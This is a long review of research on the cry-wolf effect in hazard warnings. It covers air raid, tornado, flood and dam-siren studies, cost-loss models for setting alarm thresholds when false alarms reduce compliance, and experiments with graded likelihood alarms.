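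### Air raids, wildfires and a faulty siren

The largest study of alarm response examined air raid alerts in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government coordinated the development of a phone app that warns people of air raids. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) matched more than 3,000 alerts with location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how far people moved in the minutes before and after each alert.

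Movement increased sharply after an alert as people hurried to shelter, but this response was much weaker from July to September than in the spring. The data did not support the explanation that people had found shelter closer by. In the first two months the devices' altitude fell after an alert, as it would if people went underground, but later it hardly changed. The response also weakened among people who stayed at least 100 metres from home, and so could not have switched to sheltering in an inner room there.

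To test for a cry-wolf effect, Van Dijcke and colleagues split the alerts by the local false alarm ratio over the previous two weeks. The response faded about equally where the ratio was high and where it was low. They then split the alerts by how long people had spent under alert in the previous three weeks. At first the response was similar in both groups, but in later months it fell further among people with longer exposure. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

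The evidence against a cry-wolf effect is weaker than it looks. If most alerts in every area passed without a local attack, the two halves may have differed too little to change how people responded. People may also have judged the alerts by national news or their whole experience of the war, rather than by the last two weeks in their own area.

Another possible explanation for the evidence of fatigue is that sheltering is expensive. Euromaidan Press' *What does a Russian air raid alarm cost Ukraine’s economy?* reports on research from Bocconi University and the National Bank of Ukraine into the economic damage from the alarms, which can make people lose hours or even days of work. Longer alerts raise the cost of protection, so under the cost-loss rule people may sensibly shelter less often even if the alerts are as accurate as before.

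The fading response to alerts probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's movements after alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, or 35% to 45% of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties might have been avoided. These estimates assume that the early link between movement and casualties was causal.

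People can also respond less to repeated warnings when the danger is real. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* followed 580,000 devices during the wildfires of February 2024 in Valparaíso, Chile. After the first alerts, connectivity in the warned areas dropped by 80% within an hour and a half as people left. Later messages had less effect, perhaps because many people willing to leave had already gone. A declining response alone therefore does not show a cry-wolf effect.

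Carnation, a small town in Washington State, is a more convincing case. It lies downstream of a dam, and a siren warns residents to evacuate if the dam fails. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024) reports that the siren gave eight false alarms in four years. The first, in July 2020, came with a spoken message that the dam had failed, and residents jammed the roads as they fled. The mayor says nobody came when he drove to the evacuation site after later alarms. One resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

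Eight alarms in one town are only anecdotal evidence. But alarm overload can hardly explain how residents responded, because apart from the weekly tests they heard a false alarm only about once every six months. The dam never failed, and every evacuation order they heard was false.

A single false alarm seems to do less damage. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the system's first public alert, and it came after a year of almost daily missile alerts. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards, including some outside the alerted area. Most were still willing to follow earthquake alerts and tolerated false ones, though they were less tolerant of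 these than of false missile alerts. The survey measured stated intentions, which may differ from what people do at the next alert.

### Tornadoes and floods

Simmons and Sutter analyzed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where tornado warnings had a higher false alarm ratio, after allowing for other factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of advance warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

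Simmons and Sutter measured the outcome that matters most, but they did not observe how anyone responded to a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The published coefficients imply that a ratio 10 percentage points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

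These people seemed unaware of the false alarm ratio that apparently influenced them. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2, although the ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived ratio, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether people acted.

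Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, obtained different results from online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents estimated the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, whereas the actual ratio was about 87%. The actual ratio again did not predict the perceived one, but this time it did not predict protective action either. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted on a warning.

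Lim and colleagues' null result is informative because the sample was large. The reported p-values imply, with 95% confidence, that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher lowered the odds of protective action by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Both figures are much less than the 18% in the telephone survey. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, unless the telephone survey's margin of error is too narrow. It may be, because the 804 people came from only 17 places and so had at most 17 different false alarm ratios.

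The link between perceived false alarms and *more* protective action is harder to trust. Respondents who thought warnings were accurate were also more likely to act, and perceived accuracy was almost unrelated to perceived false alarms, when the two should be near opposites. The questions were about how frequent false alarms were, which is not the same as the share of warnings that are false. Someone who follows the weather closely may notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often.

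*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports the opposite association in a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. People who thought that flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, though the association was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come. The actual false alarm ratio in their municipality again had no significant relationship with the perceived ratio, whichever definition of a correct warning the study used.

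If this association is causal, issuing fewer false flood warnings might not help much, since people's beliefs did not follow the actual ratio. But causation may also run the other way, because someone who stayed at home during a flood warning has a reason to decide afterwards that such warnings are unreliable.

### The claim that warning fatigue is a myth

Many disaster researchers doubt that false alarms weaken the public's response at all, and some call warning fatigue a myth. Trainor and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that much of the research on natural hazards has found no cry-wolf effect, citing studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods.

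One good reason to expect the public to differ from students in a laboratory is that most people receive few warnings. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, or one every five months, whereas a child in Bonafide's study set off about 24 alarms an hour. Few people will keep an accurate count of events so far apart, which may be why the survey respondents' estimates were so poor.

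People may also see a false alarm about a storm as more of a lucky escape than a mistake. Lim and colleagues found that relief and gratitude rose when a tornado did not appear, while anger did not change. After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, an account of a workshop on phone alerts, reports that participants in an earlier workshop in Japan thought officials should send alerts even if some turn out to be a "swing and miss".

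Mackie (2011) also explains in *Crying Wolf* that people usually respond to a public warning by looking for further evidence, such as by checking the wind and the horizon or asking neighbours, rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. A warning can therefore be useful even to someone who doubts it, because it can prompt them to check. If officials withheld warnings to protect credibility that was not at risk, people would lose this prompt and gain nothing.

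Eaves, Dyer and Renwick wrote *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* after a coastal evacuation in Wellington, New Zealand, led to complaints of overreaction. They argue that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response as long as the basis for the warning is well understood. They think the greater danger is a loss of trust in the institutions that issue warnings, and they recommend public reviews after each event to explain the decision.

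These arguments count against the idea that people stop listening after false alarms, but not against the idea that they respond more slowly. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of people said that after a false alarm they would seek more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. People may have only minutes to do this before a tornado hits. Respondents also said they would listen more, but such statements are weak evidence of what they will do.

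Mackie also found that researchers who dismiss warning fatigue often contradict themselves. One who called the cry-wolf effect a myth meant only that it does not *always* weaken warnings. Another saw little evidence for warning fatigue but wrote in the same paper that repeated cyclone warnings can lead to "inattention, complacency and desensitisation". Some of the dispute is therefore about whether the effect is universal, and the laboratory experiments gave no reason to think it is.

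### Why the findings differ

Whether people can check an alarm against other information explains part of the pattern. Controllers can see the aircraft, and *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* reports that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms. Carnation's residents could not see the dam, which is 16 miles upstream, and they seem to have lost faith in the siren. The laboratory experiments on checking also support this explanation. But people who can check may respond more slowly, and checking can be dangerous during a tornado or an air raid.

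The effort of responding may also matter. Sheltering from a tornado at home usually takes a few minutes, while evacuating before a flood can mean a night away. Someone who doubts a warning has more reason to ignore it if obeying takes more effort, which would fit the negative link in Kyushu and the lack of one in Lim and colleagues' data. The difference in effort does not explain why Trainor and colleagues found a large effect for tornadoes.

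There is less evidence that people forgive false alarms if they understand the cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. People who gave the first, more forgiving definition were no more likely to take protective action. In Breznitz's experiments, explaining a cancelled threat did not restore its credibility. Explaining a threat beforehand may help, however. Ukrainians responded about 50% more strongly to air-raid alerts on days when the government had publicised credible intelligence about Russian plans, although the real danger may also have been greater on those days.

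Confounding could account for much of the remaining disagreement. Places with different false alarm ratios also differ in wealth, housing and exposure to danger, which can affect casualties and behaviour. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning members of the British public to forecasts of different quality.

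Participants in this online experiment played ten seasons, each with either a normal or an extreme climate. At the start of each season they received 500 points and a forecast, with a warning if the stated probability of an extreme season was at least 60%. They then said how many points they would pay for full protection. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third received forecasts prone to misses. In the accurate group, 28% of warnings were false on average, because even a correct probability of 70% leaves a 30% chance of a normal season. In the false-alarm group, 57% were false.

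People who had experienced more false alarms offered less money for protection after a warning, but their offers when there was no warning did not change. Differences between places cannot explain this cry-wolf effect. The effect was small compared with that of the forecast probability, and people still paid more when the stated risk was higher.

The group whose forecasts were prone to misses offered more for protection whether or not there was a warning. This is surprising because about 82% of that group's warnings were false by design, the highest share of any group. But these participants received a warning in only one season out of six, or one or two in the first nine, and they repeatedly went through extreme seasons without one. They had far more opportunity to learn that extreme seasons were common than that warnings were unreliable. The same may be true of people who hear a tornado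 warning twice a year.

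## Where to set the threshold when false alarms reduce compliance

If people obey fewer alarms when more of them are false, the best threshold can be higher than C/L. How much higher depends on the compliance curve, which gives the share of alarms that people obey at each threshold.

### A model with imperfect compliance

Roulston and Smith worked out the effect for weather warnings. Each day a forecaster calculates the probability p of a storm and issues a warning if p is above a threshold t. Without a warning nobody acts, and the expected loss is pL. After a warning, a share q of people pay C for protection and the rest take the risk, so the expected cost is

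qC + (1 − q)pL

The warning therefore saves q(pL − C) compared with silence.

The average over many days depends on how often each forecast probability occurs. Roulston and Smith start by assuming that all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common and that the forecasts are reliable, so that a storm follows 30% of the forecasts of 30%. Storms then occur on half of all days. Writing c for C/L, the average daily cost as a fraction of L is

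J = 1/2 − q[(1 − t²)/2 − c(1 − t)]

The 1/2 is the cost with no warnings. The share of days with both a warning and a storm is (1 − t²)/2, and the share of days with a warning is 1 − t, so the bracket is the net saving if everyone obeys. If q is the same at every threshold, J is lowest where the bracket is largest, at t = c, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith then let compliance rise with the threshold, in the simplest possible way: q = t. If the forecaster warns at a probability of 30%, then 30% of people obey, and if the forecaster warns only when certain, everyone does. Putting t in place of q and setting the derivative of J to zero gives

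(3/2)t² − 2ct + c − 1/2 = 0

and the solution that minimises the cost is

t = 2c/3 + √(4c² − 6c + 3)/3

As protection becomes very cheap and c approaches 0, the best threshold approaches 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas under the cost-loss rule it would approach 0.

The table shows the results for c = 0.1, the ratio in their version of Aesop's fable.

| Policy | Days with a warning | False alarm ratio | Compliance | Cost per unit of loss |
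|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0% | – | – | 0.50 |
| Threshold of 0.10 | 90% | 45% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Threshold of 0.59 (the best) | 41% | 21% | 59% | 0.33 |
| Threshold of 0.10, everyone obeys | 90% | 45% | 100% | 0.095 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.59 increases the saving from warnings about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.17. This is still less than half of the 0.405 that the same forecasts would save if everyone obeyed.

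The assumption that q = t is pessimistic. At a threshold of 0.10, 55% of the warnings are true, but only 10% of people obey them. The students who matched their response rate to the share of true alarms would have obeyed 55%. If compliance equals the PPV, which is (1 + t)/2 in this model, the best threshold for c = 0.1 is 0.37 instead of 0.59, and raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.37 cuts the cost only from 0.28 to 0.25. As protection becomes very cheap, the best threshold approaches 0.33 rather than 0.58. The best threshold is well above C/L under both assumptions, but how far above and how much there is to gain from raising it differ between them.

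### Why the gain can be small for rare hazards

Severe storms occur on fewer than half of all days, and forecasters seldom give them a high probability. Roulston and Smith therefore repeated the analysis with an exponential distribution, in which high forecast probabilities are rarer than low ones. They also replaced q = t with q = t^λ, where λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. At λ = 0, everyone obeys every warning. At λ = 3, 22% of people obey when the threshold is 60%, and only 0.1% obey when it is 10%.

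Raising the threshold helps most when confident forecasts are fairly common, protection is cheap and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With c = 0.01, λ of about 0.2 and almost evenly spread forecasts, the best threshold is about 0.30, which more than halves the expected cost compared with a threshold of 0.01. With c = 0.5, the choice of threshold hardly matters.

When hazards are rare and people are very intolerant, the gain is below 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings and the forecaster can almost never give one. Suppose the hazard occurs on 10% of days, c is 0.1 and λ is 3. The best threshold in the model is 0.40. At that threshold, warnings cover only 9% of the hazards and 6% of people obey them, so the warnings reduce the total cost by about 0.5%. Full compliance at a threshold of 0.10 would reduce it by 37%. The forecaster cannot solve this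 problem by moving the threshold, and would do far more good by finding a way to make people respond.

This result weakens one of the model's applications. The UK Met Office issued its early warnings of severe weather at a forecast probability of 60%, far above the cost-loss ratios usually associated with such weather. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to their figure of 58% and suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it. However, the 58% comes from evenly spread forecasts, which they consider rarely appropriate for extreme events. In the more realistic version, a threshold of 60% implies a λ that may be above 3, and then choosing 60% over a much lower threshold saves very little.

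### How much compliance has to rise

A designer can judge whether to raise the threshold without knowing the whole compliance curve. If people ignore true and false alarms equally often, the saving from an alarm is the saving under full compliance multiplied by the share of alarms that people obey. Raising the threshold therefore increases the saving only if it increases compliance by a larger factor than it reduces the saving under full compliance.

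For the earlier detector with a d' of 3 and a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the best threshold was 2.27 with an obedient operator and a C/L of 0.01. The table gives the factor by which compliance must rise to justify a higher threshold. The last column shows the saving if the share of alarms people obey equals the share that are true.

| Threshold | PPV | Hit rate | Saving if all obey | Rise in compliance needed | Saving if compliance equals PPV |
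|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 6% | 77% | 64,400 | – | 4,000 |
| 2.50 | 10% | 69% | 62,300 | 1.03-fold | 6,200 |
| 3.00 | 27% | 50% | 48,200 | 1.3-fold | 13,000 |
| 3.39 | 50% | 35% | 34,100 | 1.9-fold | 17,000 |
| 4.00 | 83% | 16% | 15,700 | 4.1-fold | 13,100 |

Raising the threshold to 3.39, so that half of the alarms are true, is worthwhile only if compliance rises at least 1.9-fold. Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so the change will certainly do harm if people already obey more than 53% of the alarms at the lower threshold. A small increase is much safer. Going from 2.27 to 2.50 almost halves the number of false alarms, and compliance needs to rise by only about 3% to make this worthwhile, because the total cost changes slowly near its minimum.

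Whether the laboratory results support a higher threshold depends on whether people can check an alarm. Manzey's students who could not check answered about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and roughly half at 0.5. That threefold rise would easily justify a threshold of 3.39. When students could check and were not too busy, they dealt with nearly every alarm even at a PPV of 0.1. Compliance then has little room to rise, so the higher threshold would be a mistake. The first group's figures may also overstate the benefit where misses are very harmful, because the experiment penalised both errors equally.

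The calculation should use the response rate to true alarms where possible. If an operator ignores mainly false alarms, using the overall response rate will make a low threshold look worse than it is.

### The alarm and the operator as one detector

An operator who can check an alarm adds evidence of their own. In Sorkin and Woods's joint model, the operator responds to an alarm by examining a second noisy channel, then decides whether to act.

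The best threshold for an alarm alone is not the best for an alarm and an operator working together. Suppose the same detector is paired with an operator who looks only when the alarm sounds. The operator's evidence is independent of the alarm's and has a d' of 2, and the operator always applies the best possible criterion to it. If checking is free, the best threshold for the alarm falls from 2.27 to about 1.93, because the operator filters out many of the extra false alarms. The pair then catches 81% of hazards, compared with 75% if the alarm stays at 2.27, and the saving rises from 68,400 units to 71,000.

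But the lower threshold also gives the operator 27,900 alarms to check per million cases instead of 12,300. If each check costs more than about a sixth as much as a full response, the extra checks cost more than the extra hits are worth, and 2.27 is the better setting. If the additional work makes the operator careless, the case for a high threshold is even stronger. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend taking the operator's workload into account when choosing the alarm's settings, and calculate that this can bring large gains.

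They also found that the pair may achieve only a narrow range of hit and error rates. In the example, an operator who looks only after an alarm cannot catch a hazard that the alarm missed, so the pair's hit rate cannot exceed the alarm's. A check also adds little if the operator sees the same misleading reading that set off the alarm.

Wickens and Colcombe infer from the analysis that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. The pilots in their study did better with the lower of two thresholds, but even at that threshold 72% of the alarms were true.

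Real operators are also unlikely to use the alarm as well as an ideal operator would. When an alarm sounds, an operator should require less evidence of their own before acting, and the more trustworthy the alarm, the larger this shift should be. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their criterion in the direction the aid indicates, but by less than they should. A threshold calculated for an ideal operator may therefore be wrong for a real one.

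### Trust that rises and falls

In the models so far, compliance depends only on the threshold. It probably also depends on recent events, and a run of bad luck can damage trust in a well-chosen warning system. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated this over 1,000 years for a town that receives flood warnings.

For each year, the model generates the highest river flow and an imperfect forecast of it. The forecaster issues a warning if the probability that the river will overtop the town's defences exceeds a threshold. If a flood follows a warning, the damage depends on the town's preparedness, which runs from 0 to 1. A fully prepared town suffers 20% of the damage that an unprepared one would, and a town with a preparedness of 0.5 suffers about 45%.

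Preparedness is the average of memory and trust. Memory jumps after a damaging flood and then fades, with a half-life of 25 years. Trust in the warnings rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood, and stays the same in years when the forecaster correctly issues no warning. In one stretch of the simulation, several false alarms within a decade reduce the town's trust. When a severe flood comes about twelve years later, the warning is correct, but the damage is greater than it would have been in a model without trust.

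Sawada and colleagues found that setting the threshold too low increased losses even when protective action cost nothing. Under the cost-loss rule, free protection would justify a warning at the slightest risk. But in the simulation, a false alarm still has an "implicit cost" because it leaves people less prepared for the next flood. This matters particularly for floods, where acting on a warning costs only about 2% of the damage it can avoid, according to an estimate the researchers cite.

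The threshold mattered more in a town with high defences than in one that flooded often. Frequent floods keep memories fresh and give the forecaster many chances to earn trust. Behind a high levee, memories fade and correct warnings are rare, so a few false alarms can do lasting harm to trust. The choice of threshold also depended more on trust when forecasts were accurate, because the forecaster was then free to adapt the threshold to the public. With poor forecasts, only a narrow range of thresholds performed tolerably.

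These conclusions depend heavily on how much the model changes trust after each warning or miss. When the researchers made a false alarm lower trust by 0.8 and a miss by only 0.1, the best threshold rose, and when they swapped the two figures, it fell. If misses are rare, and trust rises by 0.1 after a true warning and falls by 0.1 after a false one, trust grows only while more than half of the warnings are true. If a false alarm lowers trust by 0.8 instead, more than eight in nine must be true. Almost no alarm for a rare hazard meets either standard, so the model would predict a collapse of trust in systems that people still obey.

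In *Socio-meteorology* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani concede that their rule for trust "is not fully supported by empirical data". They add that most studies of the cry-wolf effect in weather concern tornadoes and that no one has done systematic econometric studies for floods. One tornado study they cite, by Ripberger and colleagues, found that false alarms had a significant effect over the long term but not the short term, which fits poorly with a model in which trust changes after every event.

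### When the authority and the public have different costs

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) shows that partial compliance can arise without irritation, between an authority and an evacuee who both reason perfectly but weigh the consequences differently. In the paper's model, the authority receives a signal from an imperfect detector and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee knows how accurate the detector is but sees only the order, and decides whether to leave or stay.

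Suppose that the probability of a real threat is 1% and that the detector is right 90% of the time. A threatening signal raises the probability to 8.3%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.11%. The evacuee, who loses a day's work by leaving, is willing to go if the probability is at least 5%. The authority cares less about the lost work. It puts the burden of an evacuation at 0.05% of the harm that evacuating can prevent, and the burden of issuing the order at 0.03%. Because these add up to less than 0.11%, it would like the evacuee to leave even after a reassuring signal.

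If the evacuee obeyed every order, the authority would order an evacuation every time. An order would then carry no information, only 1% of orders would be justified, and the evacuee would do better to stay. If the evacuee obeyed no orders, the authority would have no reason to pay for one. The equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, lies between these extremes. The authority orders an evacuation after every threatening signal and after about 8% of the reassuring ones, so 5% of its orders are justified. At 5%, the evacuee is indifferent between leaving and staying, and obeys about 48% of orders. At that rate of obedience, the authority's average benefit from an order after a reassuring signal equals what the order costs, so the authority is indifferent between issuing it and not.

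Rigos and colleagues conclude that the best remedy is a better detector. In the example, raising its accuracy from 90% to 93% would be enough. A reassuring signal would then be reliable enough that the authority would no longer want an evacuation, and the evacuee, knowing this, would obey every order. Making orders more expensive to issue would also make them more credible, but it wastes money.

The authority in the example would also get full compliance with its existing detector if it could bind itself to order evacuations only after threatening signals, because 8.3% of its orders would be justified and the evacuee requires only 5%. But after each reassuring signal, the authority would be tempted to break the rule. A published threshold that outsiders can audit could therefore be worth more than one that officials adjust as they see fit.

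The game is a limited account of the cry-wolf effect because the evacuee already knows how accurate the detector is and does not learn from false alarms. Nobody in the game can see smoke or ask a neighbour, either. Rigos and colleagues accept that researchers still need to validate the model, and that few data sets follow the same people through repeated evacuations.

### Is it right to second-guess the public?

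A forecaster who believes that people should act at a probability of 10%, but waits until 40% to warn them because they are tired of false alarms, is no longer simply reporting the danger. Roulston and Smith expect many forecasters to feel uncomfortable about this, but they argue that a forecaster who sets the threshold at C/L is also guessing about behaviour, by assuming that false alarms do not affect compliance. Forecasters who do not want to make such guesses should publish only probabilities and let people apply their own thresholds.

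That advice suits a shipping company better than the operator of a siren, which can only be on or off. People may also respond differently to a probability than to an instruction. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared the two in an experiment in which people could pay to avoid a possible loss. How much the forecast influenced people depended on whether it favoured what they would have done anyway or called for something different, so agencies that publish probabilities still need to consider how people will react. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note for warning agencies, nevertheless recommends routinely including uncertainty in warnings, in a form that a wide range of people can understand.

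A more serious objection is that a higher threshold harms the people who would have obeyed. In the example with a d' of 3, raising the threshold from 2.27 to 3.39 may help sceptics, but it nearly halves the saving for someone who obeys every alarm. That person misses warnings of real hazards because other people don't believe the alarms. The total harm may still fall, but an agency that raises the threshold should at least be aware of this trade-off.

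Once an agency starts to manage its credibility, its best policy can include misleading people. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models a public agency that has private information about a series of threats and wants people to believe both its current and future warnings. In the solution, an agency with a poor reputation downplays threats, one with a good reputation sometimes exaggerates them, and only one with a middling reputation reveals everything it knows. Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher (2018), in *Optimal Credible Warnings*, find nearly the opposite for floods, with low credibility leading the decision maker to warn at lower probabilities. They also find that forecasts with unrealistic extreme scenarios can leave a society stuck with many false alerts and little trust. Reasonable models can therefore give opposite answers on whether an agency that has lost the public's trust should raise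 or lower its threshold.

### How little is known about compliance

The strongest argument against large adjustments is that nobody knows the compliance curve well. Roulston and Smith call it "poorly understood" and chose their formulas for convenience rather than from data. They add that people in a town may copy their neighbours rather than decide independently. If compliance also depends on recent false alarms, the best threshold will change over time.

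The field studies of tornado warnings lead to incompatible conclusions when applied to the break-even of 1.9. Raising the threshold from 2.27 to 3.39 would lower the false alarm ratio by 44 percentage points. At the rate in Trainor and colleagues' telephone survey, this would multiply the odds of protective action by about 2.4, so the change would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one person in five obeyed warnings at the lower threshold. The largest effect compatible with Lim and colleagues' surveys would raise the odds about 1.3-fold, and the change could never be worthwhile. In a survey of 640 students that Sawada and colleagues cite, the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each percentage point of *perceived* false alarms. This would imply a rise of at most about 1.6-fold, which is also too little. All of these figures extrapolate the results to a hazard and a range of false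 alarm ratios that the surveys did not cover.

Sawada and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by LeClerc and Joslyn in 2015, in which people used forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. False alarms had so little effect that the experimenters found no evidence that reducing them would significantly increase compliance.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter estimated the tradeoff from deaths and injuries instead of from what people say they do. They calculated that the fall in the US false alarm ratio between 1986 and 2004 reduced tornado deaths by 4% to 11%. They also found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms. If they are right, its warning threshold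 was already at or below the best one. But the estimate may be confounded, and it does not show how much higher the best threshold might be.

Even with evidence this weak, a designer can raise the threshold slightly above the one that would be best if users obeyed every alarm, because this does little harm if compliance doesn't change. A large increase would certainly make the alarm miss many more real events, while compliance might not improve. Before making a large increase, the designer should measure how often the alarm's actual users respond to true alarms at two or more thresholds.

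## Graded alarms, second checks and other ways to ease the tradeoff

With a single threshold, a reading barely above the line sets off the same alarm as one far above it. In the earlier example with a d' of 3 and one hazard in 1,000 cases, the threshold of 2.27 produced about 12,300 alarms per million cases, and 6% of them were true. About 700 of those alarms came from readings above 3.39, and half of these were true, compared with only 3.6% of the rest. Because every alarm sounds the same, the operator cannot tell which ones are more likely to be true.

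### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm has several thresholds and shows roughly how probable the hazard is, for instance with amber for a possible hazard and red for a probable one. The table shows how much a two-level version could save in the example, compared with no alarm. One column assumes that people obey every alert. The other assumes that the share of alerts they obey at each level equals the share that are true.

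| Alarm | Saving if all obey | Saving if compliance equals PPV |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 2.27 | 64,400 | 4,000 |
| One threshold, at 3.39 | 34,100 | 17,000 |
| Amber from 2.27, red from 3.39 | 64,400 | 18,100 |

The two-level alarm helps sceptics slightly more than a higher single threshold does, and it leaves people who obey the alarm no worse off. This only works if people treat the two levels differently.

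Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, a type of graded alarm, in 1988 and tested one on only four people, who were also tracking a moving target. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the alarm improved responses to the alarm task when tracking was difficult but had no effect on the tracking.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test in the simulated chemical plant. Two alarm systems each gave an alert for 68 of every 100 containers. One always showed a red light, which was right 43% of the time. The other, a graded system, split the same alerts into 16 red alarms, 88% of them true, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of them true. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people answered about 70% of the alarms from the red-only system. With the graded system, they answered 99% of the red alarms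 and 31% of the amber warnings.

Judging by these figures, the extra level seems to have mostly saved needless work. Assuming people could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level, users of the plain alarm answered about 20 of the 29 true alerts and 27 of the 39 false ones, while users of the graded alarm answered about 19 true alerts and 13 false ones. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber warnings, where ignoring an alert was less likely to be a mistake.

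The levels also helped people decide what to check. In another part of the 2014 experiment, people could inspect a container before acting. Users of the plain alarm inspected 92% of the containers it flagged, while users of the graded alarm inspected 92% of the amber cases but only 37% of the red ones, and repaired the other red ones immediately. The graded-alarm users made no more mistakes than the plain-alarm users and had more time for their other task.

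Wiczorek and colleagues then gave some of 44 students a system with one more alert level. These students answered all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings (half true) and only 1 of 34 yellow warnings (18% true). They made fewer wrong decisions than students with two levels of alert, who made fewer than students with a plain alarm. But they improved by making fewer unnecessary repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ reliably between the systems. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had treated yellow like green, which would turn the system into a plain alarm with a higher threshold.

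The same laboratory later tried a plain alarm with that higher threshold, and it did better than either graded system. By design it missed about 7 of 30 faulty containers, while a plain alarm with a low threshold missed about one. People using the higher threshold still let the fewest faults through, because they obeyed nearly every alarm, whereas people using the low threshold ignored many true ones.

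This does not make a high threshold the right choice for rare hazards. Three in ten containers were faulty, so an alarm could be right 69% of the time and still catch most faults. In the example with one hazard in 1,000, an alarm that is right just half the time misses 65% of hazards, and responding to every alarm does not prevent those misses.

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third level in their experiments with student pilots. A red border or the words "conflict conflict" announced a predicted conflict, and an amber border or "traffic traffic" announced a borderline case. On average, pilots with the three-level alarm detected conflicts no faster and no more accurately than with an on-off alarm. Their tracking error was 7% higher in the first experiment, and in the second they detected conflicts less accurately when tracking was hard.

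The way the levels were set may explain this result. In the two experiments, 81% and 71% of the top-level alerts were true, compared with 78% and 72% of the alerts from the on-off alarm. A red alert therefore gave the pilots almost no more information than an on-off alarm, and they had an additional signal to interpret. In the chemical plant, by contrast, the red light was twice as likely to be correct as the on-off alarm.

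### Giving the probability

A stated probability is a graded alarm with very many levels. It lets people apply their own cost-loss ratios and makes false alarms less surprising, since a 30% forecast implies that nothing will happen seven times out of ten.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compared this remedy with a change of threshold. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 and an icy, unsalted road cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the probability of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid advised salting when the probability reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, which produced false alarm ratios of 68%, 64%, 60% and 53% respectively. Half of the people with the aid also saw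 the probability of frost.

People followed the advice more at a ratio of 64% than at 68%, but they had a good reason to disregard the aid with the 68% ratio, which recommended salt on nights when it was not worth the money. Among people who saw only the advice, lowering the ratio from 64% to 60% did not significantly change compliance, trust or the quality of decisions.

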